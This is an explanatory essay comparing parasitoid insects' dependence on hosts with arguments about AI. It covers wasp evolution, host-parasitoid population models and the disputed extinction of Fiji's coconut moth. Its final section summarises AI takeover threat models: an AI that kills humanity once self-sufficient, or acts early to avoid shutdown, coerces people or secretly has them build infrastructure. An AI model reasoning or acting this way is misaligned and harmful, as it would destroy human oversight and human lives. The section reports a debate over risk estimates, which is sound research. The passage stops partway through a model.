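Blaimer, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, built a tree from about 1,100 stretches of DNA in 765 wasps, ants, bees and sawflies. The earliest Hymenoptera lived about 280 million years ago and ate plants, as most sawflies still do. Parasitoid life most probably arose once, about 234 million years ago, in the common ancestor of the wasp-waisted insects and a small family of parasitoid wood wasps. Earlier studies, which used different fossils and methods, gave dates for that ancestor ranging from 200 to 270 million years ago. The date is therefore less certain than the single origin, which Blaimer and colleagues still found when they rearranged the disputed branches of the tree.

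Parasitoids evolved repeatedly among flies and beetles, probably much more recently in flies. Biologists may not have found all the origins yet. *Ant parasitoidism in checkered beetles*, published in March 2026, describes a beetle that develops inside ant cocoons, the first beetle recorded as a parasitoid of ants.

The order Hymenoptera contains 75 to 80 percent of the described species of parasitoid insects. If Blaimer and colleagues are right, all of these inherited the habit from one ancestor, so they count as one independent test, not thousands, of what parasitoid life does to a lineage. The flies and beetles would provide better tests, but biologists have studied them much less. In *Genomic Resources for Goniozus legneri, Aleochara bilineata and Paykullia maculata* (2019), Kraaijeveld, Neleman and colleagues published draft genomes of a parasitoid beetle, a fly and a wasp related to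 bees, and noted that research had focused almost entirely on one group of wasps.

### Descendants that gave up hosts

About 70 percent of described Hymenoptera are still parasitoids. In the reconstruction by Blaimer and colleagues, no lineage gave up the habit for roughly 90 million years. Gall wasps, whose young feed on swellings they induce in plants, appeared about 105 million years ago. Three more changes occurred among the stinging wasps, starting about 80 million years ago. Bees began to raise their young on pollen, while ants and the family that includes hornets began eating both prey and plant food. Two smaller wasp families also became predators.

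In the stinging groups, the change involved how mothers and workers feed the young. A parasitoid leaves her egg with one host, which has to last until the larva is grown. A bee stocks a nest with pollen, and ants and social wasps bring food to their larvae as they grow. An ant colony still kills insects, but each larva can eat parts of many insects, and none of those insects has to stay alive while the larva grows.

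These lineages lost their dependence on hosts through evolution, which an individual wasp cannot do by leaving its host. In bees and gall wasps, the killing ended as well. A parasitoid's host usually dies because larvae feed on it or because of what the wasp does to make that feeding possible, and a lineage whose larvae eat pollen needs neither. In ants and hornets, hunting replaced parasitism, so the change benefited other insects much less.

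Bees and gall wasps exchanged one dependence for another, since they cannot reproduce without plants. Blaimer and colleagues suggest that the spread of flowering plants made the move to plant food possible. Most estimates place the origin of flowering plants between 130 and 180 million years ago, before the first of these wasps returned to plant food. That order is consistent with the explanation but does not show that flowering plants caused the change. If they did, some parasitoids gave up hosts because another food had become available, not because a long history of parasitism had made them better able to live without hosts.

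Lineages that gave up hosts could still diversify. In one of the analyses by Blaimer and colleagues, most groups of bees gained species, net of extinctions, nearly three times as fast as the rest of the tree. They found no comparable increase when parasitoids first evolved.

The return to plant food did not simply undo the earlier genetic changes. *Large-scale Genome Analyses Provide Insights into Hymenoptera Evolution* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared bees, a gall wasp and two fig wasps, whose ancestors had separately gone back to eating plants. No gene family had grown or shrunk in all three groups. The gall wasp and the fig wasps had fewer genes of two kinds that parasitoids use in venom, and more genes for digesting sugar. Sawflies have many copies of a gene that may help them cope with plant poisons, but none of the three groups had as many. Because the comparison included only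 one gall wasp and two fig wasps, some of these differences may be peculiar to those species.

### From paralysed hosts to active ones, and back

The first parasitoid wasps were probably idiobionts, which stop the host's development when they attack. According to Cuny and Poelman, their larvae fed from the outside on hosts hidden in places such as wood. Some descendants became koinobionts, whose hosts continue to feed and grow. This allowed a wasp to attack younger hosts, and a larva living inside the host could not be separated from its food. But the larva had to cope with a host that was still changing and might become a worse place to live.

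The change was sometimes reversed. In *Phylogenomics of braconid wasps (Hymenoptera, Braconidae) sheds light on classification*, Jasso-Martínez, Santos and colleagues (2022) built a tree of 393 species from the family that includes *Cotesia*. They concluded that the ancestor of one large branch was a koinobiont that lived inside its host, that one of its descendants became an idiobiont that fed from the outside, and that four later lineages became koinobionts again.

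*Spathius agrili*, the wasp that paralyses beetle larvae under ash bark, belongs to this branch. If the reconstruction is correct, its distant ancestors left their hosts able to move and feed. A lineage can therefore leave its hosts active for millions of years and then evolve to paralyse them immediately, without becoming any less dependent on them.

The ancestral states are uncertain because this habit has changed so often. Sharanowski, Ridenbaugh and colleagues studied the same family and its closest relatives in *Phylogenomics of Ichneumonoidea (Hymenoptera) and implications for evolution of mode of parasitism*. They found many changes between strategies, and their reconstructions of the family's ancestor varied with the method of analysis. Among those relatives, koinobionts that live inside caterpillars evolved several times, according to *Dietary Challenges for Parasitoid Wasps*.

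The shape of the tree is also partly unsettled. *Hybrid capture data unravels a rapid radiation of pimpliform parasitoid wasps* used up to 93 genes but could not resolve the early branches of one group, possibly because many lineages split at almost the same time. Blaimer and colleagues and He and colleagues also disagree about where the superfamily containing all these wasps belongs. The evidence that some lineages changed strategy is strong, but the estimated number and order of those changes could shift as researchers add species.

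### Larvae that feed on blood

*Cotesia* and *Glyptapanteles* belong to the subfamily Microgastrinae, which attacks only caterpillars and may contain more than 46,000 species. *Glyptapanteles* larvae eat only the caterpillar's blood and fat body, according to Arias-Penna, Whitfield and colleagues (2019) in *A species-level taxonomic review and host associations of Glyptapanteles (Hymenoptera, Braconidae, Microgastrinae)*. The caterpillar usually dies only after the larvae have come out. Cuny and Poelman describe blood feeding as a relatively recent adaptation. It lets the host live some days longer than the older habit of eating most of its tissues.

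Cuny and Poelman suggest that blood feeding helped wasps evolve from raising one larva per host to raising many. Each larva takes a smaller share of the caterpillar, but dozens of larvae together may take more than a single tissue-feeder would. A caterpillar that is still alive can also guard the wasps' cocoons. Selection could favour these traits without any benefit to the caterpillar, which still dies without breeding.

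### Whether parasitoids can make their own fat

If parasitoids became more self-sufficient over time, we would expect them to take over tasks their hosts had done for them. The best-studied test of this concerns fat. Insects use stored fat to fly and to survive without food, and fat makes up about 30 to 40 percent of the main nutrients in their eggs, according to *Variation in lipid synthesis, but genetic homogeneity, among Leptopilina parasitic wasp populations*.

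Most animals turn surplus sugar into fat. Cells first break the sugar down into a small molecule called acetyl-CoA (*Concurrence in the ability for lipid synthesis between life stages in insects*). One enzyme adds carbon to this molecule, and another, fatty acid synthase, links the products into chains of 16 carbon atoms. The cell can then attach three chains to a molecule of glycerol to make storage fat.

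Visser and colleagues (2010), in *Loss of lipid synthesis as an evolutionary consequence of a parasitic lifestyle*, tested 24 insect species and collected published results for others. Most adult parasitoids did not gain fat when they ate sugar. On the family tree, the loss of fat production coincided with the evolution of parasitoid life, and a few species seemed to have regained the ability later. *The metabolism and role of free fatty acids in key physiological processes* summarizes the proposed explanation that a larva gets plenty of fat from its host, so the ability to make fat became redundant and eventually disappeared. An adult wasp would then have to live largely on the reserves it had taken from its host.

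Later experiments cast doubt on the loss. *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps* (2021) reports that *Leptopilina heterotoma*, which attacks fruit flies, can make fat if it develops where fat is scarce. The genes for the two enzymes also appeared intact in a related wasp. A wasp raised in a fat host may leave the ability unused, and researchers testing it could mistake this for a permanent loss. If other species respond similarly, some of the losses and recoveries on the tree never happened, and researchers mistook the effects of different rearing conditions for fixed differences between species.

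In *Parasitic wasps do not lack lipogenesis*, Ruther, Prager and Pokorny (2021) fed wasps sugar containing a heavy form of carbon and looked for that carbon in newly made fatty acids. They found it in all 13 species they tested, from seven families. This method can detect small amounts of new fat even in a wasp whose total reserves are shrinking, whereas the earlier tests measured whether the reserves grew.

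The two sets of results are compatible. In *Many parasitoids lack adult fat accumulation, despite fatty acid synthesis* (2023), Visser and other researchers accept that parasitoids can make fatty acids, but maintain that many adults do not build up fat stores from sugar. The claim that parasitoids as a group have lost the whole process no longer holds. Many species still seem to depend on fat from the host, but this is weaker evidence of lasting dependence than the loss of a gene would be, because a species that still has working enzymes might use them more if its hosts became leaner.

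### Eggs that need the host's fluids

Some wasps need their hosts even before they hatch. Most insect eggs contain enough yolk to feed the embryo, and many wasps that develop inside a host still lay such eggs. Others lay eggs with little or no yolk, which swell as they absorb the host's fluids. In *Building the parasitic wasp Encarsia*, Nugnes, Garonna and colleagues (2026) compared three species of one genus.

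| Species | Size of the egg when laid (micrometres) | Yolk | Absorbs fluid from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Encarsia formosa* | 120 × 41 | Plentiful | No |
| *Encarsia lutea* | 88 × 24 | Little | Yes |
| *Encarsia pergandiella* | 74 × 19 | None | Yes |

If the eggs have similar shapes, the first is about four times the volume of the second and eight times that of the third. A mother that puts less yolk into each egg can use the nutrients for something else, such as more eggs, but eggs with so little yolk can develop only in a host's body fluids. Researchers have found the gene for the main yolk protein in *E. formosa* but not in *E. pergandiella*. He and colleagues report that repeated losses have left many parasitoid wasps without this gene, and suggest that the eggs can get nutrients from the host instead. Repeated losses are better evidence than a single loss would be that life inside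 a host can deepen dependence, though species such as *E. formosa* show that the loss is not inevitable.

### Genes lost and genes gained

He and colleagues looked for wider losses in 131 genomes. At the point on the tree where parasitoid life arose, 115 gene families had shrunk and none had grown. Another 137 families common in the wasps' plant-eating relatives were missing, while only five new ones had appeared. Many of the shrunken or missing families help to process fats, cholesterol or poisons, or to sense the surroundings. A larva that eats another insect may need fewer of these genes than one that eats leaves.

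The timing suggests a link with parasitoid life, but shrinking gene families are common throughout the order. At the origin of the stinging wasps, 434 families had shrunk and 12 had grown, although that branch later produced the bees and ants. He and colleagues also warn that gaps in the genome data, or genes that have changed beyond recognition, can look like losses.

Their comparison of metabolism is more specific. They listed the enzymes that eight sawflies share and counted how many each wasp had kept. The main group of parasitoid wasps had kept fewer than the stinging group. Many of the parasitoids, for example, lack an enzyme that converts one prostaglandin, a hormone-like substance, into another, which they may get from their food instead. The method could not detect enzymes that wasps had gained since they separated from sawflies, so it measures losses better than overall metabolic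 ability.

Parasitoid wasps have also gained genes that help them use hosts. The same genomes contain extra copies of venom protein genes. *Endoparasitoid lifestyle promotes endogenization and domestication of dsDNA viruses* describes how some wasps have taken genes from viruses and now use them to deliver substances their young need to develop inside a host. These wasps have become better at controlling hosts, which does not make them less dependent on hosts.

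Among parasites more generally, Poulin and Randhawa found that genomes had shrunk in many lineages but not in all. Tapeworm genomes have 106 to 147 million DNA letters, compared with 700 million in a free-living flatworm. Most of the parasites sequenced were medically or economically important, so the trend may not be typical.

The period of dependence on a host can also lengthen, as it did in the twisted-wing insects, a group of castrators that includes the paper wasp's parasite *Xenos*. In *A needle in a haystack*, Pohl, Batelka and colleagues (2018) describe a larva in amber about 99 million years old that closely resembles the young of one of the oldest surviving branches, and conclude that the group was already parasitic by then. According to *The First Molecular Phylogeny of Strepsiptera*, only the larvae were internal parasites at first. In a later branch, which includes *Xenos*, the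 adult females also stayed inside the host and the males began to pupate there.

### Raising a wasp without a caterpillar

Researchers can infer from a parasitoid's genes what it may lack, but they can test what it needs by raising it outside a host. *Post-Egression Host Tissue Feeding is Another Strategy of Host Regulation* describes a series of attempts to do this with *Toxoneuron nigriceps*, a wasp that eats the tobacco budworm after leaving the budworm's body. Koinobionts are the hardest parasitoids to raise on artificial food because their larvae normally live in a body that is still working.

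In the first attempt, researchers raised the wasps from partly developed eggs to the second of three larval stages on a diet without insect material. Others started with eggs only six hours old and got better results when they added substances released by the budworm's fat body. A third group gave second-stage larvae a diet containing budworm blood. All of these larvae reached the third stage, but they were transparent and fragile, whereas larvae from a caterpillar are white and sturdy. They twisted and secreted a whitish material from their mouths, as if preparing to feed on the host again or to spin a cocoon. None made a cocoon or developed further.

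About three-quarters of the larvae that grew inside a caterpillar but missed their last meal still made cocoons, so that meal cannot be all that the larvae raised on artificial food lacked. They probably also missed something earlier, when they would have been living in the budworm's blood. It could have been a nutrient, a hormone or another signal from the host's body, but the experiments did not separate these possibilities.

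The improved diets also contained material from budworms, so the larvae still depended on the host species even in the laboratory. To end that dependence, researchers would have to identify what budworm blood and fat body supply and obtain it from another source. A wild lineage would need a natural source of the same things, and its females would have to lay their eggs there. Otherwise, even a wasp raised entirely on artificial food would need a budworm for its young.

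## Population models and biological control: whether killers run out of hosts

Although a parasitoid species would die out without hosts, individual females do nothing to conserve them. A female lays eggs in the hosts she finds, and a host she passes over may feed another female's young. Since the 1930s, ecologists have tried to explain why parasitoids and their hosts nevertheless persist together, using equations, greenhouse populations and records of parasitoids released against pests.

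### A balance that never holds

In 1935 Alexander Nicholson and Victor Bailey published the model from which most later work starts. They assumed that hosts and wasps go through their generations in step, and that each wasp searches at random and independently of the others. Let N(t) be the number of hosts in generation t and P(t) the number of adult wasps. The next generation is then

N(t+1) = λN(t)e^(−aP(t))

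P(t+1) = cN(t)(1 − e^(−aP(t)))

Here λ is the number of offspring each surviving host leaves, and c is the number of new wasps that emerge from each attacked host. The searching efficiency, a, is the share of the hosts' habitat that one wasp covers in its life. The textbook chapter *Host-parasitoid relations* explains that random attacks hit some hosts several times and miss others. The average number of attacks per host is aP(t), and the chance that a host escapes attack is e^(−aP(t)). Hosts that escape produce the next generation of hosts, and the others produce the next generation of wasps.

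Both populations stay constant if the wasps kill exactly as many hosts as reproduction adds. This happens when

P = ln λ/a and N = λ ln λ/(ac(λ − 1))

University of Michigan's *Nonlinear Systems*, a set of lecture slides, works through an example with a host that doubles each generation (λ = 2), a searching efficiency of 0.068 and one wasp per attacked host. The two populations balance at about 10 wasps and 20 hosts. Ten hosts escape and leave 20 offspring, and the other ten each produce one wasp.

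Suppose there are 24 hosts and 12 wasps instead, both about 18 percent above the balance. With 12 wasps, a host's chance of escape is e^(−0.816), or 44 percent. The 10.6 hosts that escape leave 21.2 offspring, and the other 13.4 each produce one wasp. These 13.4 wasps miss only 40 percent of the 21.2 hosts, so the following generation has 17.1 hosts and 12.7 wasps. The hosts are now below their balance, but the wasps are still above theirs, so the number of hosts keeps falling. The table continues this calculation.

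| Generation | Hosts | Wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 18 | 6 |
| 8 | 39 | 14 |
| 9 | 29 | 24 |
| 11 | 5 | 9 |
| 14 | 16 | 0.4 |
| 18 | about 180 | about 25 |
| 19 | about 67 | about 150 |
| 20 | less than 0.01 | about 67 |

If these numbers are counts of whole insects in one greenhouse, the last wasp dies by about the thirteenth generation, and the hosts then increase unchecked. If they are averages per square metre over a large area, a few wasps survive the low point and multiply on the recovering hosts. In generation 19 the wasps attack nearly every host, and both species die out.

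The swings grow because the number of wasps depends on how many hosts there were a generation earlier. Wasp numbers peak just after the hosts have started to decline, and are lowest when the hosts are already recovering. In this model, each generation multiplies a small disturbance by the square root of λ ln λ/(λ − 1), which is 1.18 for a host that doubles. A full swing takes about eight generations, so each is nearly four times as large as the one before. The multiplier is greater than one for every λ above one, and neither a nor c affects it, so a less efficient wasp would not make the balance stable.

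According to the slides, greenhouse whiteflies and their parasitoid followed the model for nearly 20 generations, though under very specific laboratory conditions. Other greenhouse populations behaved differently. *Aspects of the Interaction Between a Chalcid Parasite and Its Aleurodid Host* (Burnett, 1967) describes whiteflies kept on tomato plants with the wasp *Encarsia formosa*, in three populations a year for three years. The peaks in their numbers sometimes grew, sometimes shrank and sometimes followed no pattern.

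*Encarsia* females also kill some whitefly larvae almost immediately, so no wasps develop in them. *Effects of Initial Densities and Periods of Infestation on the Growth-Forms*, another greenhouse study, describes these deaths as protecting the hosts, because they made the wasp population decline quickly. Such deaths are unlikely to fully explain why the hosts persist. When *Host-feeding enhances stability of discrete-time host-parasitoid population dynamic models* (2015) added wasps that feed on hosts to the Nicholson–Bailey model and kept their attack rate constant, the equilibrium remained unstable however fast the hosts reproduced.

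### Hidden hosts, uneven attack and scattered patches

In the model, every host is equally easy to find, which is rarely true outdoors. Some caterpillars feed deep inside a fruit or live where wasps seldom go. Suppose a host population would double each generation without wasps, and a fixed share of it is out of their reach. By the same kind of calculation, the balance between hosts and wasps becomes stable once that share exceeds about 30 percent. Above 50 percent, the hidden hosts alone produce enough offspring to more than replace the whole population, and the wasps cannot stop it growing.

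Hosts do not have to be completely safe for this to work. *Host-parasitoid relations* uses the ecologist Mark Hassell's field counts of parasitoid larvae in each of 1,303 hosts.

| Larvae in the host | Hosts observed | Hosts expected if attacks were random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,066 | 1,022 |
| 1 | 176 | 248 |
| 2 | 48 | 30 |
| 3 or more | 13 | 3 |

More hosts than expected escaped, and more than expected carried two or more larvae. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Parasitoids tend to gather on particular hosts or in particular places, so they attack some hosts repeatedly and leave others alone.

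The ecologist Robert May added this unevenness by replacing the chance of escape, e^(−aP), with

(1 + aP/k)^(−k)

where a smaller k means more uneven attack. The balance is stable whenever k is below one. Hassell's counts give a k of about 0.6. With that value, and the same λ and a as before, the balance is at about 38 hosts and 19 wasps, and a small disturbance shrinks by about 9 percent a generation instead of growing by 18. Uneven attack nearly doubles both populations, because wasps that keep finding hosts already under attack waste part of their effort. May's formula only approximates the pattern of attacks, and does not explain what causes it.

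Differences in the risk of attack between places can have the same effect. *Global redistribution and local migration in semi-discrete host-parasitoid population dynamic models* (2019) divides the hosts between two sites with different risks. The model reduces to the unstable Nicholson–Bailey case if all the hosts are at one site or the risk is the same at both.

Movement between patches can also help hosts and wasps persist, because hosts may be recovering in one patch while they are crashing in another, and migrants can resettle an empty patch. *Revisiting Comins, Hassell, and May* (2019) describes a grid of patches that would each collapse in isolation, but where numbers can stay within limits if some hosts and wasps move between patches every generation. *Local enrichment and its nonlocal consequences for victim-exploiter metapopulations* (2008) finds that patches which differ from one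 another can persist at intermediate rates of movement. Patches fail separately when there is too little movement, and they all rise and fall together when there is too much.

A shortage of food or space for the hosts can also limit the swings. The Michigan slides replace λ with e^(r(1 − N/K)), where r is the hosts' growth rate when they are few and K is the number at which they would stop increasing if there were no wasps. If r is small, both species settle at a steady level. As r rises, they enter a repeating cycle and eventually fluctuate chaotically, though within fixed bounds. The result also depends on whether crowding acts before or after the wasps attack. *A Comparative Analysis of Host–Parasitoid Models with Density Dependence Preceding Parasitism* (2020) criticizes a well-known version for leaving this order unclear. Crowding is a poor explanation for limited swings where parasitoids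 keep a pest so scarce that its food never runs short.

### Stable populations without restraint

None of these stabilizing factors requires a wasp to spare a host it could use. At equilibrium, deaths must cancel the hosts' reproduction, so if each surviving host leaves λ offspring, the share of hosts that die in each generation is 1 − 1/λ. With or without a refuge or uneven attack, a stable population loses half its hosts every generation if λ is 2, and nine out of ten if λ is 10.

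The equations do not include how long a host survives after it is attacked, so a wasp that paralyses its host at once and one that lets its host feed for two weeks have the same effect on the modelled population if they attack the same number of hosts and raise the same number of young.

Less efficient searching would benefit the wasps as a group. If every wasp searched half as much, the equilibrium numbers in the original model would double, to about 20 wasps and 41 hosts. But a single wasp that searched half as much as its rivals would leave only half as many offspring, and the rivals' young would use many of the hosts it left. Selection therefore favours better searchers, even though better searching makes the whole wasp population smaller.

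The wasp species' need for hosts eventually limits the killing. When hosts become scarce, fewer wasps are born, and the remaining hosts have a better chance of escape. This limit protects only hosts that no wasp has found. It also takes effect a generation late, which makes the simple model unstable.

### How often released parasitoids succeed

Governments and growers have tested parasitoids on a much larger scale than any greenhouse experiment. In classical biological control, they release an enemy of a pest, usually imported from the pest's native region, hoping it will establish permanently. *Adaptive evolution of a generalist parasitoid* (Zepeda-Paulo, Ortiz-Martínez and colleagues, 2013) cites more than 5,000 such introductions over 120 years, involving about 2,000 species that attack insects and related pests. Only 16 percent of the introductions both established the enemy and controlled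 the pest.

Parasitoids have done better in recent North American releases. In *Traits across trophic levels interact to influence parasitoid establishment in biological control*, Jarrett and Szűcs (2022) analysed 132 species released between 1985 and 2018. Seventy-one became established at least once. Of those, 38 controlled the pest, nine did not, and the effect of the other 24 was uncertain. These figures are not directly comparable with the 16 percent, which counts introductions rather than species.

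Failures of introduced parasitoids to establish are weak evidence that killers run out of hosts, since people normally release parasitoids where the pest is abundant. Zepeda-Paulo and colleagues mention other possible causes, namely poor adaptation to local conditions, competition with other enemies, and the loss of genetic variation when a population starts from few individuals. Some parasitoids recorded as failures may also have established, because the database relies on traps catching them in later years, and Jarrett and Szűcs warn that too little trapping could miss a species that is present.

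Biological control can succeed without eliminating the pest. A programme against the grain aphid brought the wasp *Aphidius ervi* from France to Chile about 35 years before Zepeda-Paulo and colleagues wrote about it. The wasp became the aphid's most common parasitoid there and is highly effective on cereal crops, but the researchers could still collect grain aphids from wheat and oat fields and rear the wasp from them. Both species had therefore persisted for decades. Models with uneven attack or many patches also allow this persistence, although the study did not test which factor was responsible.

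### The coconut moth of Fiji

The most disputed case is *Levuana iridescens*, a small purple moth known only from Fiji. From about 1877, its caterpillars repeatedly stripped and killed coconut palms on the island of Viti Levu, until growing coconuts there was no longer profitable. *Historical Review of Control Programs for Levuana iridescens* (Hoddle 2006) describes about 16 years of failed or impractical remedies, including arsenic sprays, smoke, and lamps, which attracted none of the moths because the species flies by day. A £5,000 reward also produced no solution.

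In 1925 entomologists in Malaya collected 20,000 caterpillars of a moth related to *Levuana*, many of which carried the larvae of a tachinid fly, *Bessa remota*. They shipped the caterpillars on potted palms, and 315 live adult flies reached Fiji after a 25-day journey. Nobody knew whether the flies would accept *Levuana*, but they attacked it immediately. By January 1926 the team had bred and released 32,621 flies. Within six months of the first releases, *Levuana* was almost undetectable on Viti Levu.

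A coincidence is unlikely after nearly half a century of outbreaks, though this was not a controlled experiment. The authorities also acted as if the problem was over. In 1928 they stopped inspecting boats for the moth, and they never needed the spraying barge they had built to fight outbreaks on other islands.

Some biologists later concluded that the fly had driven the moth extinct. Francis Howarth called this one of the best-documented extinctions, and according to a claim summarized by UC Riverside, the last known specimen dated from 1929. The moth has been on the official list of extinct species since 1996.

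Museum records rule out the early date. In a collection near Suva, Hoddle found moths caught in 1941 and others labelled December 1953, from an outbreak that affected 100 palms. An entomologist reported seeing the species as late as 1956, 31 years after the fly's release. Nazari, Tarmann and Efetov (2019), in *Phylogenetic position of the ‘extinct’ Fijian coconut moth*, treat the 1953 and 1956 records only as possible observations, but they accept the 1941 specimen, which still means that the moth and the fly coexisted for at least 16 years.

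No one knows what happened to the moth after 1956. Hoddle argues that reports ended partly because people stopped looking. Coconuts lost value, British research teams went home, and publications on Fijian farm pests fell from about 11 a year before 1966 to fewer than three a year from 1967 to 2004. Another moth now makes the same marks on palm leaves. Rarity is also a poor guide to extinction in this family of moths. Biologists presumed one Asian species extinct until it broke out in Indian cardamom plantations 100 years after it was first described.

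Hoddle and a colleague searched for nine days in 2002 and offered villagers US$100 for a specimen, without result. In 2004 Hoddle hung traps among tall palms for four weeks and caught neither the moth nor *Bessa*. Nobody has reported the fly since 1956 either. If the fly had other hosts, it should have survived, so its absence from the traps suggests the search was too brief to find a rare insect. Alternatively, the fly may have depended on *Levuana* more than people assumed and disappeared with it.

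Biologists also disagree about whether the moth was native to Fiji. If it was, its loss from Fiji would mean the loss of the species, but if it came from elsewhere, it may survive in its original home. Hoddle thinks it was probably an invader, because it had persistent outbreaks, spread to nearby islands from 1916 and had no specialized parasitoids. But searches in New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and elsewhere in the 1920s did not find it.

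Nazari and colleagues compared the DNA and anatomy of museum specimens of *Levuana* with those of related species. They placed it closest to an Australian genus and suggest that it had lived in Fiji for a long time. They think it became a pest when farmers planted coconuts inland, away from the coastal winds that had kept its numbers down. When the moth reached Fiji is still uncertain, because the DNA alone did not give it a stable position on the family tree and having an Australian relative does not date its arrival.

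In the web article *Levuana iridescens*, Hoddle also disputes the wider belief that introduced insects have driven other insects extinct, arguing that it lacks plausible scientific evidence. The Fijian records support the narrower conclusion that a parasitoid can make an abundant host extremely rare within months, but it is much less certain whether the parasitoid drove the host extinct.

### Specialists and killers with other hosts

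*Bessa* did not control the moth everywhere. On Nukulau and Makuluva, two small islands off Viti Levu, outbreaks continued after the releases. The entomologists who ran the campaign assumed that the islands had no other hosts for the fly to live on when the moth was scarce. If they were right, the moth did better where the fly depended on it more.

The Nicholson–Bailey model shows how a parasitoid with several host species can eliminate one of them and survive. A specialist's numbers fall when its only host becomes scarce. But suppose other hosts keep the number of wasps at 15, however scarce the first species becomes. The first species then multiplies by 2e^(−0.068 × 15), or 0.72, in each generation. Starting at 20, it falls below one in the tenth generation. Any steady number of wasps above ln λ/a, about ten in this example, eventually eliminates the host unless it has a refuge or some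 other escape.

A generalist is more dangerous to a rare host only if it keeps looking for that host. Hoddle points out that rarity can protect an insect because its enemies have trouble finding it. Generalists may also attack a new host less often than specialists do. *Drosophila suzukii*, a fruit fly from Asia, has spread through the United States, where native generalists parasitize fewer than 10 percent of its young.

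Istas and Szűcs (2023), in *Biological control potential of a laboratory selected generalist parasitoid*, tested whether breeding could improve one of these generalists, the wasp *Trichopria drosophilae*. In laboratory cages, wasps from lines that had spent ten generations on the Asian fly reduced fly emergence on raspberries, cherries and blueberries by an average of 85 percent.

Istas and Szűcs then compared the improved wasps with *Ganaspis brasiliensis*, a specialist from Asia, in cages that each held a raspberry plant and infested fruit. The specialist produced more adult offspring, but both species reduced fly numbers equally. The cages contained no other hosts, and Istas and Szűcs expect the two wasps to perform differently in the wild, where the generalist can attack other flies. Since the generalist gets fewer offspring from each fly it kills, it would struggle more to sustain itself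 on that host alone.

Among the parasitoids that Jarrett and Szűcs analysed, the average species could develop in about eight host species, and one could use 71. Those whose hosts were closely related to one another were more likely to establish themselves, but the effect was marginal. Parasitoids with a wide host range did better when the pest they were released against fed on many kinds of plant.

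A parasitoid can also harm its other hosts. *Heteropan dolens*, another moth in *Levuana*'s family, declined in Fiji after *Bessa* arrived, and some biologists have blamed the fly for the moth's supposed extinction. Hoddle found two specimens from 1963 and notes that nobody has published evidence that *Bessa* attacks the species or can develop in it. The moth also lives on other Pacific islands, so the species would not have gone extinct even if it had disappeared from Fiji.

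## How the comparison is used in arguments about AI

The idea that dependence would restrain machines is older than computers. In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on us to exist (quoted in Lo and Zhao 2026, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*). In recent versions, the claim is usually only that an AI would have to keep people alive until it could replace them.

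### Why killing everyone might be suicide for an AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI to everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. The research project AI Impacts replies on its blog that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and their replacements come from a global supply chain with only a few key firms at each step. Much of the necessary skill exists only in engineers' heads.

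A capable AI might work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts answers that the AI could not be sure it had succeeded without practising, and that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than a hidden goal. The AI might instead coerce or persuade the people who have the skills, but there are many of them, in many countries. If the AI did not care whether it survived, the argument would fail, but so would much of the reason to expect it to seek power, since survival and resources matter most to a system with long-term goals. A reader commenting under the post objects that it overstates the difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side.

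An AI that still depended on people might kill them and live on existing stocks. It could act before it had a working chip industry if it was confident enough that it could build one before its chips wore out. With everyone dead, most demand for electricity would disappear, and the AI could use the fuel and materials meant for people. It would have to weigh the risk of failing to rebuild against the risk that people would shut it down, or create a rival, while it waited. If the second risk seemed larger, it might act before it was independent. It might also misjudge its own abilities. Parasites that depend completely on a host can also kill it too soon, as *Pasteuria* does when its water flea dies before any spores have formed.

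In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) defines when AIs would stop depending on people. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had dropped dead. The definition covers hardware as well as software, including the power plants, the chip factories and the robots that maintain them. AIs would have to reach this point before killing the last person, or they would die out too. But Cotra adds that AIs might get people to build what they needed in secret, as a misaligned system does in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. They might also take control of the world while still needing people for physical work.

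*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how an AI might kill everyone without superhuman intelligence. The AI first gains power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser of an elected politician. It then has robots build more robots, with chip factories as the main obstacle, which might take about a year. The AI attacks the rest of the world only once this economy can run without people. The post does not cover why the AI would want to kill anyone. According to the post, an economy of the necessary size would be hard to hide, and an AI could also rule by enslaving people, without building robots at all.

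### How many people AI still needs

Nobody has measured how many people today's AI systems need to sustain them. Cotra and Lee discuss the best guesses in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and would like someone to map the whole production chain and track the number as it falls. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might manage with people it had coerced or who had joined it willingly.

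Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, expects people to remain necessary for decades. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots each year, but the robots' hands are much less capable than human ones, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is of little use. Many jobs would still need a person at the particular mine or telephone pole to do the last one percent of the work. Lee also suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

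Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on these tasks, and that a sufficiently general system could learn the rest by trial and error. It might do without robots by designing tiny self-copying machines modelled on living cells. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's middle estimate is 50 years. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

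Another post in Planned Obsolescence divides the path into three stages. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could keep it going without people, even if badly. At "parity", removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output, because working with them would lose more output than they added. Cotra thought AI research was already close to adequacy, but that the production of chips, power and everything else AI runs on would reach it later.

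### A model in which dependence can reward good treatment

Lo and Zhao ask when AI systems that help people would outcompete those that don't. As in the models of when parasites should kill their hosts, whatever behaviour leaves the most copies becomes common, without any system having to plan it. The copies in an AI lineage share a trained model and much of their infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them. Their recovery depends partly on people, who may prefer to restore the copies that have helped them.

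Let p be the chance of such a failure in each cycle of training and deployment. A copy that helps people gives up a share c of the resources it could have used to multiply. Let f be the share of copies that help. In the simplest case, people restore only those. The lineage can also restore some copies itself, and h is its capacity to do so as a fraction of people's capacity. In a normal cycle, the lineage grows in proportion to 1 − cf, and after a failure in proportion to f + h. Apart from a constant, its long-run growth rate is

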